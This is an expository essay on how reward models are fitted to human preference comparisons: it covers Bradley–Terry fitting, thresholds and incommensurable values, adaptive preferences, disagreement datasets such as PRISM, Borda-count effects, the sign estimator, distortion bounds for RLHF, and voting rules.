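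Uneven attention across pairs can change the order of the fitted weights, while equal attention changes only their scale. Suppose three replies are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who compares each pair 100 times. The flaws of the worst reply are obvious next to the middle one, but the other differences are hard to see. Following Xing's example, the person picks the best reply over the middle one 60 times, the best over the worst 60 times, and the middle over the worst 88 times. The best reply wins 120 comparisons and the middle one wins 128. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts the middle reply first. More answers of the same kind wouldn't correct this, even though the person usually picks the better reply in each pair.

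Xing also analysed a task in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Recording response times might therefore help show how large a difference someone perceives. But someone who never notices a factual error may answer quickly, so response times alone wouldn't reveal every hidden difference.

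Attitudes to risk can also be mistaken for values. Suppose a robot's faster route has a 1 percent chance of a collision, and a person reacts as if the chance were 6 percent. A model that assumes people use the true probability can fit that caution only by treating a collision as six times as bad as the person thinks it is. The robot might then accept far too much other harm to avoid a collision.

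Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this with simulated users who chose between a robot's possible movements around pedestrians. Some of these users overweighted rare events and minded losses more than they valued equal gains. A model that estimated these tendencies separately chose better actions for them than one that assumed people maximise expected utility, but the simpler model did better for users who did maximise expected utility. The simulation shows that attitudes to risk can be mistaken for values, but not how often this affects estimates of real people's values. It also leaves open whether an assistant should correct for someone's caution about rare disasters or respect it as part of what they want.

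### Thresholds and refused trades

A weighted sum lets enough of one feature make up for a lack of any other. Many people don't reason this way about moral choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about whom they would give a kidney to and why. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it approached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis live on average. Two participants counted dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young.

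The interviews also give some support to weighted sums. Several participants added up points for each patient, and when the researchers described five ways of deciding, many said assigning weights to features was closest to their own. But they could give only relative weights, such as counting dependents for less than the chance of a successful transplant. Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it indicated quality of life. Thresholds came up often enough that an analyst should check for them, even though stated reasons aren't a perfect record of how people decide.

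A threshold can be hard to detect from a model's predictive accuracy. Suppose a fourth reader, Dan, can't use a reply unless its detail is at least 0.5. Among usable replies, he cares only about warmth. He ranks the three replies C, A, B, because C is usable and warm, A is usable but cold, and B is unusable. A weighted sum produces the same ranking if the weight on warmth is between 0.43 and 1 times the weight on detail.

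Dan now chooses between a cold reply with a detail score of 0.5, written (0.5, 0), and a very warm one with a detail score of 0.4, written (0.4, 1). He picks the first because he can't use the second. A weighted sum ranks the first higher only if his weight on warmth is less than a tenth of his weight on detail. No set of weights fits both this choice and his ranking.

If replies are spread evenly over both features, and Dan picks the warmer of two unusable replies, the best-fitting weights are about (1.4, 1), and they still predict 86 percent of his choices. But they give (0.4, 1) a utility of 1.56 and A a utility of 1.4, so the assistant would send Dan a warm reply he can't use instead of a cold one he can use.

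Adding a feature that is 1 when detail reaches 0.5 and 0 otherwise solves the problem. Weights of 2 on that feature, 1 on warmth and 0 on detail then reproduce all of Dan's choices. But the analyst has to know that there is a threshold and where it is. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns such rules from a person's choices. The method first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, ignoring the feature or letting its effect level off. It then combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. How it transforms one feature can also depend on another, as when dependents count only if the patient is young.

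These models predicted kidney-allocation choices at least as well as earlier ones. Because the models describe explicit rules, people can also check whether they recognise their own reasoning in them. One interviewee worried that an AI system would not "have my thought process" and might prioritise the wrong things.

A person might refuse to accept any dishonesty from an assistant, however warm it makes the reply. If honesty is a yes-or-no feature and warmth has a maximum, a large enough weight on honesty can represent this refusal. If honesty comes in continuous degrees, and the person won't give up even the smallest amount for any gain in warmth, no utility function can represent their preferences, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. A fitted model would still give honesty a finite weight, which wrongly implies that the person would accept some dishonesty for a large enough gain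 in warmth.

### Values without a common scale

People may also struggle to compare two options because the values involved are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that no consistent utility function can fully represent human values such as liberty, equality and mercy. On this view, no set of weights is correct.

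Joseph Raz proposed a test for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable, rather than equal, if neither is better than the other and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equal in value, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but often it doesn't.

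Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a law job or a music job, and remains so after the law job's salary is raised. To fit those choices, a weighted sum must give the raise no value. But the person would always take the law job with the raise over the same job without it, which a weighted sum can only represent by giving the raise some value. The person has noticed the raise but doesn't think it settles the choice between law and music, so an analyst would be wrong to attribute the contradiction to limited attention.

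Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that options with no common unit of value can still be comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. But both were clearly more creative than a bad painter. Chang says Mozart and Michelangelo are *on a par*, a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. If Chang is right, giving each option a single number can't record every comparison correctly.

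The usual reply is that people's choices reveal trade-offs, whatever people say about them. The person with two job offers eventually takes one. Workers accept more dangerous jobs for higher pay, and economists use the difference in pay to estimate how much money people will accept for a small increase in their risk of death. An assistant also has to respond somehow, so it must act on some trade-off even if its developers refuse to state one. Spizzirri accepts that a system must choose, but objects that any weighting used to make the choice brings back the common measure that pluralists deny.

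The reply succeeds as a defence of using fitted weights for prediction, because they can summarise how someone usually resolves a conflict whether or not the values share a scale. But they don't show that the person thinks the gain made up for the loss. One interviewee in the kidney study chose a patient with a dependent over one who would live longer, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A weighted sum represents that choice as a net gain and leaves out the interviewee's sense that something important was lost.

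Raz also argues that refusing some trades is part of having certain values. Someone who would put a price on a friendship doesn't understand friendship in the usual way. If an assistant asks people for such a price, a refusal may be more informative than an answer.

### When a sincere preference is a poor guide

Even if the model correctly describes how someone trades features off, and their answers are stable, they may want something because of a mistaken belief. Ana may choose detailed replies because she believes they are more accurate. If they aren't, her weight of 1 on detail reflects a false belief as well as a taste, and more detail won't give her the accuracy she wants.

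In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's *manifest* preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The two may differ in the kidney surveys, where a participant who thought that skin cancer in remission was likely to return might have chosen differently after learning the odds. Freedman and colleagues suggest that anyone who sets real priorities should be able to consult experts about such prognoses. Some interviewees also said that more information about the patients could change their decisions.

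Information may not help if people have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated such *adaptive preferences* with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprivation can change how people see their own lives in this way. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but under 3 percent of the widows did, although Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier.

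Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and had not protested until a government programme encouraged them to see this as a wrong. A survey taken before the programme might have given clean water a low weight. Their answers could have been consistent and sincere, so neither repeating the questions nor improving the model's fit would have revealed the problem.

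Adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner who can no longer run may take up chess and come to love it, and nobody needs to correct the new preference. Elster therefore separates adaptation without the person's awareness from a deliberate effort to want what is possible. Nussbaum instead compares people's lives with a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as being healthy and taking part in politics. Neither approach works with choices alone, because Elster's requires knowing how a preference formed and Nussbaum's requires a view of what matters that doesn't come from the person's own preferences.

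Some preferences are about other people's lives. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines citizens who don't swim but want their town to build a swimming pool instead of a theatre, because they admire athletes and think sport deserves support. Dworkin calls this an *external* preference, as opposed to a *personal* preference about one's own enjoyment. He argues that counting external preferences gives some people's interests extra weight because others approve of them.

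Fitted weights mix what people want for themselves with what they want for others. If Ana ranks replies that strangers will read, a high weight on detail could mean that she likes detail or that she thinks other people ought to read more carefully. The difference matters when an assistant uses the weight to write for Ana. The kidney studies avoid this ambiguity because the choices concern only other people, but for the same reason their weights provide little evidence of what the participants want for themselves.

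Ignoring every external preference would go too far, since it would exclude a parent's wish for a child to be happy. Harsanyi proposed excluding only hostile preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. Robert Goodin points out in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that people often have views about which of their own preferences should count. Someone ashamed of their envy might want an adviser to disregard it. Leaving out preferences based on that envy would then respect the person's own judgement.

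### Correcting people's preferences

These problems are part of a broader case against using preferences as the target for AI systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and that aligning an AI system with one person means matching that person's preferences. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a choice. A record of the choice loses most of those values and reasons. For example, someone who values kindness has some understanding of what counts as kind in a new situation, which a weight on warmth doesn't capture.

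Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should instead follow normative standards suited to its role. A good tutor sometimes withholds the answer a pupil asks for, and a pupil who wants to learn can accept this. The pupil's preferences still matter as evidence about how to help. The argument applies even if fitted weights predict perfectly, because knowing that the pupil will ask for the answer doesn't settle whether the tutor should give it.

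The best defence of preferences is that, because raw choices are unreliable, the standard should be what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected. This addresses Ana's false belief about detail. It also keeps the standard tied to Ana. A standard based on the assistant's role could impose someone else's idea of what is good for her. Anyone who rejects idealised preferences has to explain who else should decide what counts as helping her, and why she should accept their view.

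Nobody can observe idealised preferences, and they may not be definite enough to estimate. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the assumption that an analyst who removed people's errors would find a coherent set of preferences underneath. The kidney studies give this criticism some support. Four interviewees revised their views during one conversation, and some of the unstable participants may not have formed settled views. Given different information in a different order, the same person might reach different considered preferences.

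Developers who correct people's choices also risk *paternalism*, or overriding people for their own good. If an assistant decides that, on reflection, Ana would prefer shorter replies and silently shortens them, she will have trouble noticing if it is wrong about her. The assistant could instead tell her that detailed replies are no more accurate than short ones and let her choose again. This corrects her belief without deciding for her, though it doesn't help much with adaptive preferences, which can survive accurate information.

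Another option is to let people correct the estimates themselves. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that describes its inferences in ordinary language. A language model first proposes ten features for a type of choice, such as emotional depth and humour for films. In the experiments, each participant made 20 choices. After each one, the system showed some participants three inferences, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The system then fitted weights to the choices while pulling the weights towards the participant's corrections. This works like shrinkage, but towards what the person has said instead of the population average.

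The researchers compared the corrected weights with weights fitted to the same features without corrections, with about 150 people in each group.

| Type of choice | Correction allowed | Change in prediction accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (no reliable change) |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 |

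In all four groups, participants preferred the summary based on the corrected weights. That includes the people who could only keep or remove inferences about films, whose corrections didn't improve the predictions.

Participants may have preferred the corrected summary for several reasons. The corrections may have captured what they value in films better than 20 choices could. The corrections may also have described the viewers they would like to be. For example, someone who usually watches comedies might want to be a lover of historical dramas. Or people may prefer a summary that they helped to write. Researchers could help separate these explanations by letting participants watch films chosen with each set of weights, then asking which choices they were glad of.

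## What one reward model does when people disagree

Ana and Chloe want different replies, however accurately their weights are estimated. Most developers still fit one reward model to everyone's answers. The effect of using one model depends on how much people disagree and how the fitting procedure combines their conflicting answers.

### How much people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, collected in late 2023, between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants wrote the opening messages, often about their values or a controversial topic, and scored up to four models' replies from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who did the scoring. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

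In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others. Some of this disagreement comes from the topics, because people wrote their own prompts and a model can be good at recipes but poor at politics. But Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

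They then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans, the average rating across the whole US sample tended to be higher than when it was a representative sample of 100 Americans, but non-white participants were worse off.

PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it contains little direct evidence of how people differ over the same replies. Community Alignment, a dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains more of this evidence. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts.

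The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in those countries about everyday requests, such as advice on talking to one's mother. Participants chose among a language model's default reply and three others selected to express different values, such as one traditional, one secular and one balanced. Preferences varied widely within each country but followed a similar pattern across countries. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

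However, that figure leaves out every case where a participant chose the default reply. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, and it usually leaned the same way as the other models' answers. So some people who prefer a traditional reply to a secular one may still like the default best, perhaps because of its style.

If every reply to a grieving person is secular, comparing the replies can't reveal who wanted a religious one. In ordinary sets of four replies, 15 percent included one expressing traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent, so they used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset.

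In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies about gender on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply differed 85.3 percent of the time, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Agreement within each group was also low, so a separate reward model for each group would still pool people who disagree.

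Some of this apparent disagreement comes from annotators answering inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them wouldn't have cancelled the error.

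### Ranking by Borda count

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare every pair of replies equally often, and each chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own weights. The analyst pools their answers without recording who gave them.

| Preference | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 64.6% | 0.2% | 46.0% |
| A over C | 57.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% | 36.8% |
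| B over C | 33.2% | 36.8% | 85.8% | 51.9% |

The *Borda count* scores an alternative by how often it beats the others across all voters. A's score here is the average of 46.0 and 36.8 percent, or 41.4 percent. With unlimited data, a pooled Bradley–Terry model that can give each reply any score ranks the replies in the order of their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central identity to Ernst Zermelo.

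The proof starts from the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a reply's score, which is proportional to the reply's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the best fit this slope is zero, so each reply's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate.

The predicted win rate of a reply with score s against a randomly drawn reply is the average of

1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

over the scores r of all the replies, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. This average rises with s, and the list of scores r is the same for every reply. A reply with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher fitted score.

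| Reply | Borda count | Fitted score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.4% | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| B | 53.0% | 0 | 2.10 |
| C | 55.6% | 0.07 | 1.91 |

C comes first, so a system trained to maximise this reward would send everyone C. Yet B beats C in 52 percent of direct comparisons and beats A in 54 percent. B also has the highest average utility, if we can compare the three people's utilities. C comes first because it beats A more often than B does.

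The winner can also depend on how consistently people answer, even if their tastes stay the same. If the three people always chose the reply with the higher utility, A would win two thirds of its comparisons and come first, because Ana and Ben both prefer it to either alternative.

Borda count favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type gives a long summary a utility of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second type reverses these utilities, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while the medium one has an average of 1. But the medium summary narrowly has the highest Borda count,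 because two of the three types prefer it to the long one and two prefer it to the short one.

Choosing the compromise can be reasonable, for example if a polarising reply would seriously harm the people who dislike it. But the model's scores depend only on pooled win rates, so it can't limit compromises to such cases. Favouring compromises can also make an assistant bland when the polarising replies are harmless and some people would greatly value them.

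Some developers replace conflicting answers with the majority's answer before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous one. When Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using majority votes. They used GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity, and the result doesn't show whether raters on the losing side preferred the new replies.

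### The effect of which replies people compare

If everyone had the same weights, the choice of pairs wouldn't matter with enough data, because a single set of scores would fit every pair. When people's weights differ, one set of scores usually can't fit every pair, so the fitting procedure gives priority to the pairs that appear most often.

In the example, A makes up a third of the replies that people compare. If its share fell below about 17 percent, B would overtake C, even though nobody's preferences had changed. C gets its lead from beating A, and it would be compared with A less often.

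Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups liked each answer, then calculated Borda counts under different assumptions about which answers people would compare. In 20 percent of the questions, the ranking could change even though every answer appeared in some comparisons. The top answer changed in 136 questions. They didn't experiment with a reward model, but their calculation shows that the effect doesn't require an unusual pattern of opinion.

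Near-duplicate replies change the mix of comparisons in the same way. Suppose the assistant generates three paraphrases of C, and people judge them exactly as they judge C. A is now only one of six replies, so B replaces C in first place.

The number of copies may reflect the model's habits more than people's preferences. Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others. It represents replies as points in a space, draws random points from that space and weights each reply by how often it is the nearest reply to a drawn point. It then weights each comparison by the product of its two replies' weights.

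If the four versions of C together had the same weight as A and as B, C would return to first place. With this weighting, adding a near-copy barely changes the fitted scores under mild conditions. But the developers have to decide how to measure similarity. A computer may classify two medical answers as paraphrases when they differ only in the word "not", although that difference could be vital to a patient.

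### Smaller influence for people with decided preferences

Pooling also changes how much influence each person has over the fitted weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a formula for this when utility is a weighted sum and the feature differences between replies follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The pooled weights are then proportional to

the average over people of (multiplier × weights).

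A person's multiplier is the average of p(1 − p) over all the comparisons, where p is the chance that they choose the first reply. It measures how unpredictable their answers are. It is 0.25 for someone who always chooses at random and approaches zero for someone whose answers are almost fully predictable.

The formula comes from the same zero-slope condition as the Borda result. At the best fit, multiplying each feature difference by the predicted choice probability must give the same average as multiplying it by the actual probability. When the differences are normally distributed, each of these averages is proportional to a person's weights times the average slope of the logistic curve, where the slope at probability p is p(1 − p).

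Suppose the differences in detail and warmth are independent and each has a variance of 1. The multipliers are then about 0.21 for both Ana and Ben, and 0.06 for Chloe. In a simple average of the three people's weights, warmth would count 3.3 times as much as detail. In the pooled model, it counts only 1.1 times as much, because Chloe's strong preference gets a smaller multiplier.

When differences are normally distributed, this method still gives some influence to the people who care most, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the case when they say it ignores them in the limit. The multiplier approaches zero as the weights grow, but the product of the two levels off at about 0.4. Someone with Ana's tastes and unlimited intensity would therefore influence the pooled weights almost twice as much as Ana does.

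Even a limit on influence can produce a result with a very low average utility. In an example from the same paper, a population chooses between an option and an alternative that everyone gives a utility of 0. For 70 percent of people the option has a utility of 1, and for the other 30 percent we can set it at −10. The average utility is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

The first group chooses the option 73.1 percent of the time, and the second group almost never does. Together they choose it 0.7 × 73.1 percent of the time, or about 51 percent, so the pooled model gives the option a positive score and it wins. If the minority's utility were −1,000, the average utility would fall to about −299, but the two groups together would still choose the option about 51 percent of the time.

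Whether this discount is a mistake depends on why Chloe's weight on warmth is so large, and we can't tell that from her choices. If the weight is large only because she answers consistently, we should use a weight of 1 when adding up the benefits to each person. C would then have the highest average utility, and the pooled model's choice would be right.

#### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the pooled model. The usual procedure fits the scores to match the size of each majority. Their *sign estimator* picks the scores that rank the chosen reply higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the gap between the two scores.

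This ranks replies by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. For example, for every person whose relative liking for a reply is 2 points above the average, there must be someone 2 points below it. When two replies have the same average utility, these deviations balance and each reply wins half the time. If one reply's average rises, it wins more than half the time, so the majority's choice always has the higher average utility.

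The normal distribution that economists often use in mixed logit satisfies this condition. The population split 70 to 30 does not, because a few people strongly dislike the option and many mildly like it. The sign estimator would also choose that option, since it wins 51 percent of comparisons. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it would put B first, as average utility does, but the method doesn't guarantee that result because their weights aren't symmetric either.

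Counting errors also makes the fitting harder. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search for better weights. The researchers replace the sudden jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve, which they make steeper during training. Their bound on the estimation error falls roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

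The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted weights to these probabilities and treated the average of those weights as the truth. The estimated average weights were 63 degrees from the true ones with the standard method and 41 degrees with the sign estimator, where 0 means the same direction and 90 means unrelated. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs put in the wrong order from 12 to 8 percent.

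The simulated people's weights didn't have to be symmetric, so the method can help even when its main assumption fails. But a language model supplied all the preferences, and it may have made the simulated people's tastes more alike or more regular than those of real people. The standard method ordered 88 percent of the pairs correctly despite its large angular error, so the angle overstates how often the two methods would choose different replies.

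### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how bad the result can be. They measure the loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and 4 means that it may achieve only a quarter of it. This measure assumes that average utility is the right goal, which needs a separate justification.

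In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between replies according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each utility difference multiplied by β, which measures how strongly choices respond to utility. When β is 5, someone whose utilities for two replies differ by 1, the largest possible gap, picks the better reply 99.3 percent of the time.

#### A loss that no method can avoid

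If each person gives only one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. Adding more people can't reduce it, because the bound holds even with unlimited data.

We can see why by constructing a population in which every comparison splits almost evenly. Let β be 5, and call one reply special. A fifth of people give the special reply a utility of 1 and every other reply 0. The other four fifths give the special reply 0 and every other reply 0.1. When the special reply is compared with any other, the first group chooses it 99.3 percent of the time and the second group 37.8 percent. Overall, it wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as do all the other replies.

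The special reply has an average utility of 0.2, and the others have 0.08. The data don't show which one is special, so a method can only guess, and with many replies it will almost always guess wrong. It then gets 0.08 instead of 0.2, a distortion of 2.5. As in the split population, this happens because the intense minority can't choose its favourite more than 100 percent of the time, so the data understate how much it has to gain.

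Standard RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at least about β when β is large, and never more than the square of the bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on a different voting rule, achieves the bound.

#### The effect of the starting model

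With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three replies, x, y and z. Suppose β is 10. One person in 5,000 gives y a utility of 1 and the other two replies 0. Everyone else gives x a utility of 0.1, y a utility of 0 and z a utility of 1. In the training data, z appears 100,000 times as often as x or y.

Almost every comparison that includes x or y is therefore against z, and both nearly always lose. But y wins about 25 comparisons in 100,000 against z and x wins only about 22, because a few people value y highly. So the reward model scores y above x, even though x's average utility is 0.1 and y's is 0.0002.

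This wouldn't matter if the assistant could send z, which nearly everyone likes best. But suppose the starting model almost never produces z and splits its replies between x and y. The penalty lets training shift probability between x and y, but not make z common. RLHF then makes y more common, and people get about one five-hundredth of the average utility x would have given them.

The example works only if z dominates the training data while the starting model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on such a mismatch, and leave open what happens without one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) find that the mismatch causes the exponential loss, at least for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be.

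The number B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a reply appears in the training data and how often the starting model produces it, so it limits how far apart the two sets of probabilities can be. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. When the training data come from the starting model, distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

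The two results are compatible, and together they give developers who collect comparisons of their own model's replies much less reason to worry about the exponential bound. But the remaining loss grows with β, and no way of sampling replies can remove it if each person gives only one anonymous answer.

The result matters more for developers who train on other people's data. PRISM's replies came from 21 models, so a new model might rarely produce some of them. Community Alignment deliberately includes replies that a model would rarely give by default. Developers need that variety to learn what people with less common tastes want, but it also increases the mismatch between the dataset's replies and the new model's own. The theory doesn't show how much developers lose in practice by using these datasets, because distortion measures the loss for the worst possible population rather than a typical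 one.

### Recording who gave each answer

The impossibility results assume anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a population contains at least two types of people, anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal which reply has the higher average utility. They then study how much it helps to know which answers came from the same person.

Two answers per person are enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one, because people in a divided population tend to repeat their first answer. Linked pairs of answers also show how widely people's utility gaps vary, and the analyst can use that variance to correct the pooled formula:

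share preferring x ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap.

Here σ is the logistic function, and σ″ measures how sharply it curves at that point. The standard method uses only the first term.

The correction is an approximation that works best when people differ moderately. In the population split 70 to 30, the average gap is −2.3 and the variance is about 25. The first term alone predicts that people will choose the option 9 percent of the time, and the corrected formula predicts 95 percent. The true figure is 51 percent, so the correction overshoots badly in the kind of case where disagreement matters most.

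Under further assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to estimate the whole distribution of preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results of this kind for utilities that are weighted sums of features. With that distribution, developers could aim for something other than the highest average utility, such as avoiding replies that leave some people much worse off.

If someone from every type judges every pair, the analyst can recover the order of the average utilities by keeping only the unanimous answers. Among those answers, the odds of x over y are the product of each person's odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person's odds are e raised to their utility gap, so the product is e raised to the sum of the gaps.

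For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all choose B over C about 10.5 percent of the time, and all choose C over B about 6 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.75, or e^0.56, and B's total utility exceeds C's by exactly 0.56. The unanimous answers correctly rank B above C, whereas the pooled model ranked C higher. But the analyst discards the roughly 84 percent of cases in which the three disagree. With more types of people, unanimous answers would be even rarer.

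Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is hard to avoid in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With more than three types of people, any such method that is guaranteed to reach the right result with enough data must ignore every case of disagreement. The theorem covers methods that handle each set of answers separately and use the replies only through the probabilities the language model gives them.

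The researchers tested the unanimous method on real pairs of replies with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The resulting reward model agreed with the average utility on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for an ordinary pooled model. However, they kept generating new answers from the simulated users for each pair until all three types agreed. Asking real annotators repeatedly would cost money, and people might remember their previous answer instead of judging afresh.

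A more practical option is to estimate each person's or group's utilities separately, average them, and use the averages to decide which reply in each pair counts as better. This uses the disagreements as well as the unanimous answers. But it needs enough answers from each person or group, and any error in the scale of someone's weights changes their influence on the average.

All these methods depend on what developers recorded when they collected the data. PRISM and Community Alignment link each answer to an anonymous identifier, so an analyst can group one person's answers without knowing who that person is. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's older HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but doesn't show which comparisons came from the same annotator.

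## Combining people's rankings by voting rules

Voting avoids errors in the scale of people's weights, because a voting rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the alternatives.

*Majority rule* compares two alternatives at a time. If Ana and Ben rank three replies A, C, B, and Chloe ranks them B, C, A, then A beats B by two votes to one and beats C by the same margin. An alternative that beats every other alternative this way is a *Condorcet winner*. For full rankings of three replies, the *Borda count* gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place, so A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2.

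Both rules choose A whether Chloe's weights are (0, 1), (0, 6) or (0, 600). Ignoring the size of her weights loses something important only if her 6 reflects how much she cares, and not just how consistently she answers.

The pooled reward model put C first because its Borda counts came from noisy answers to single comparisons, whereas the votes here use each person's underlying order.

Majority rule and the Borda count can also disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colours blue, red, green, and two people rank them red, green, blue. A majority ranks blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Without green, blue would win under both rules.

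A defender of the Borda count could reply that where people rank green is useful information, because the two people who put green above blue may dislike blue strongly, while the other three rank red just below their favourite. But the gaps in a ranking also depend on which colours are available, just as a pooled reward model's ranking depends on which replies people compare.

### When majorities go in a circle

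Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana shares the assistant with two new people. Ella likes both detail and warmth, and Finn dislikes both.

| Person | Weights (detail, warmth) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | A, C, B |
| Ella | (0.5, 1) | C, B, A |
| Finn | (−1, −0.9) | B, A, C |

Ana and Finn prefer A to C, Ana and Ella prefer C to B, and Ella and Finn prefer B to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner either, because each reply gets 3 points.

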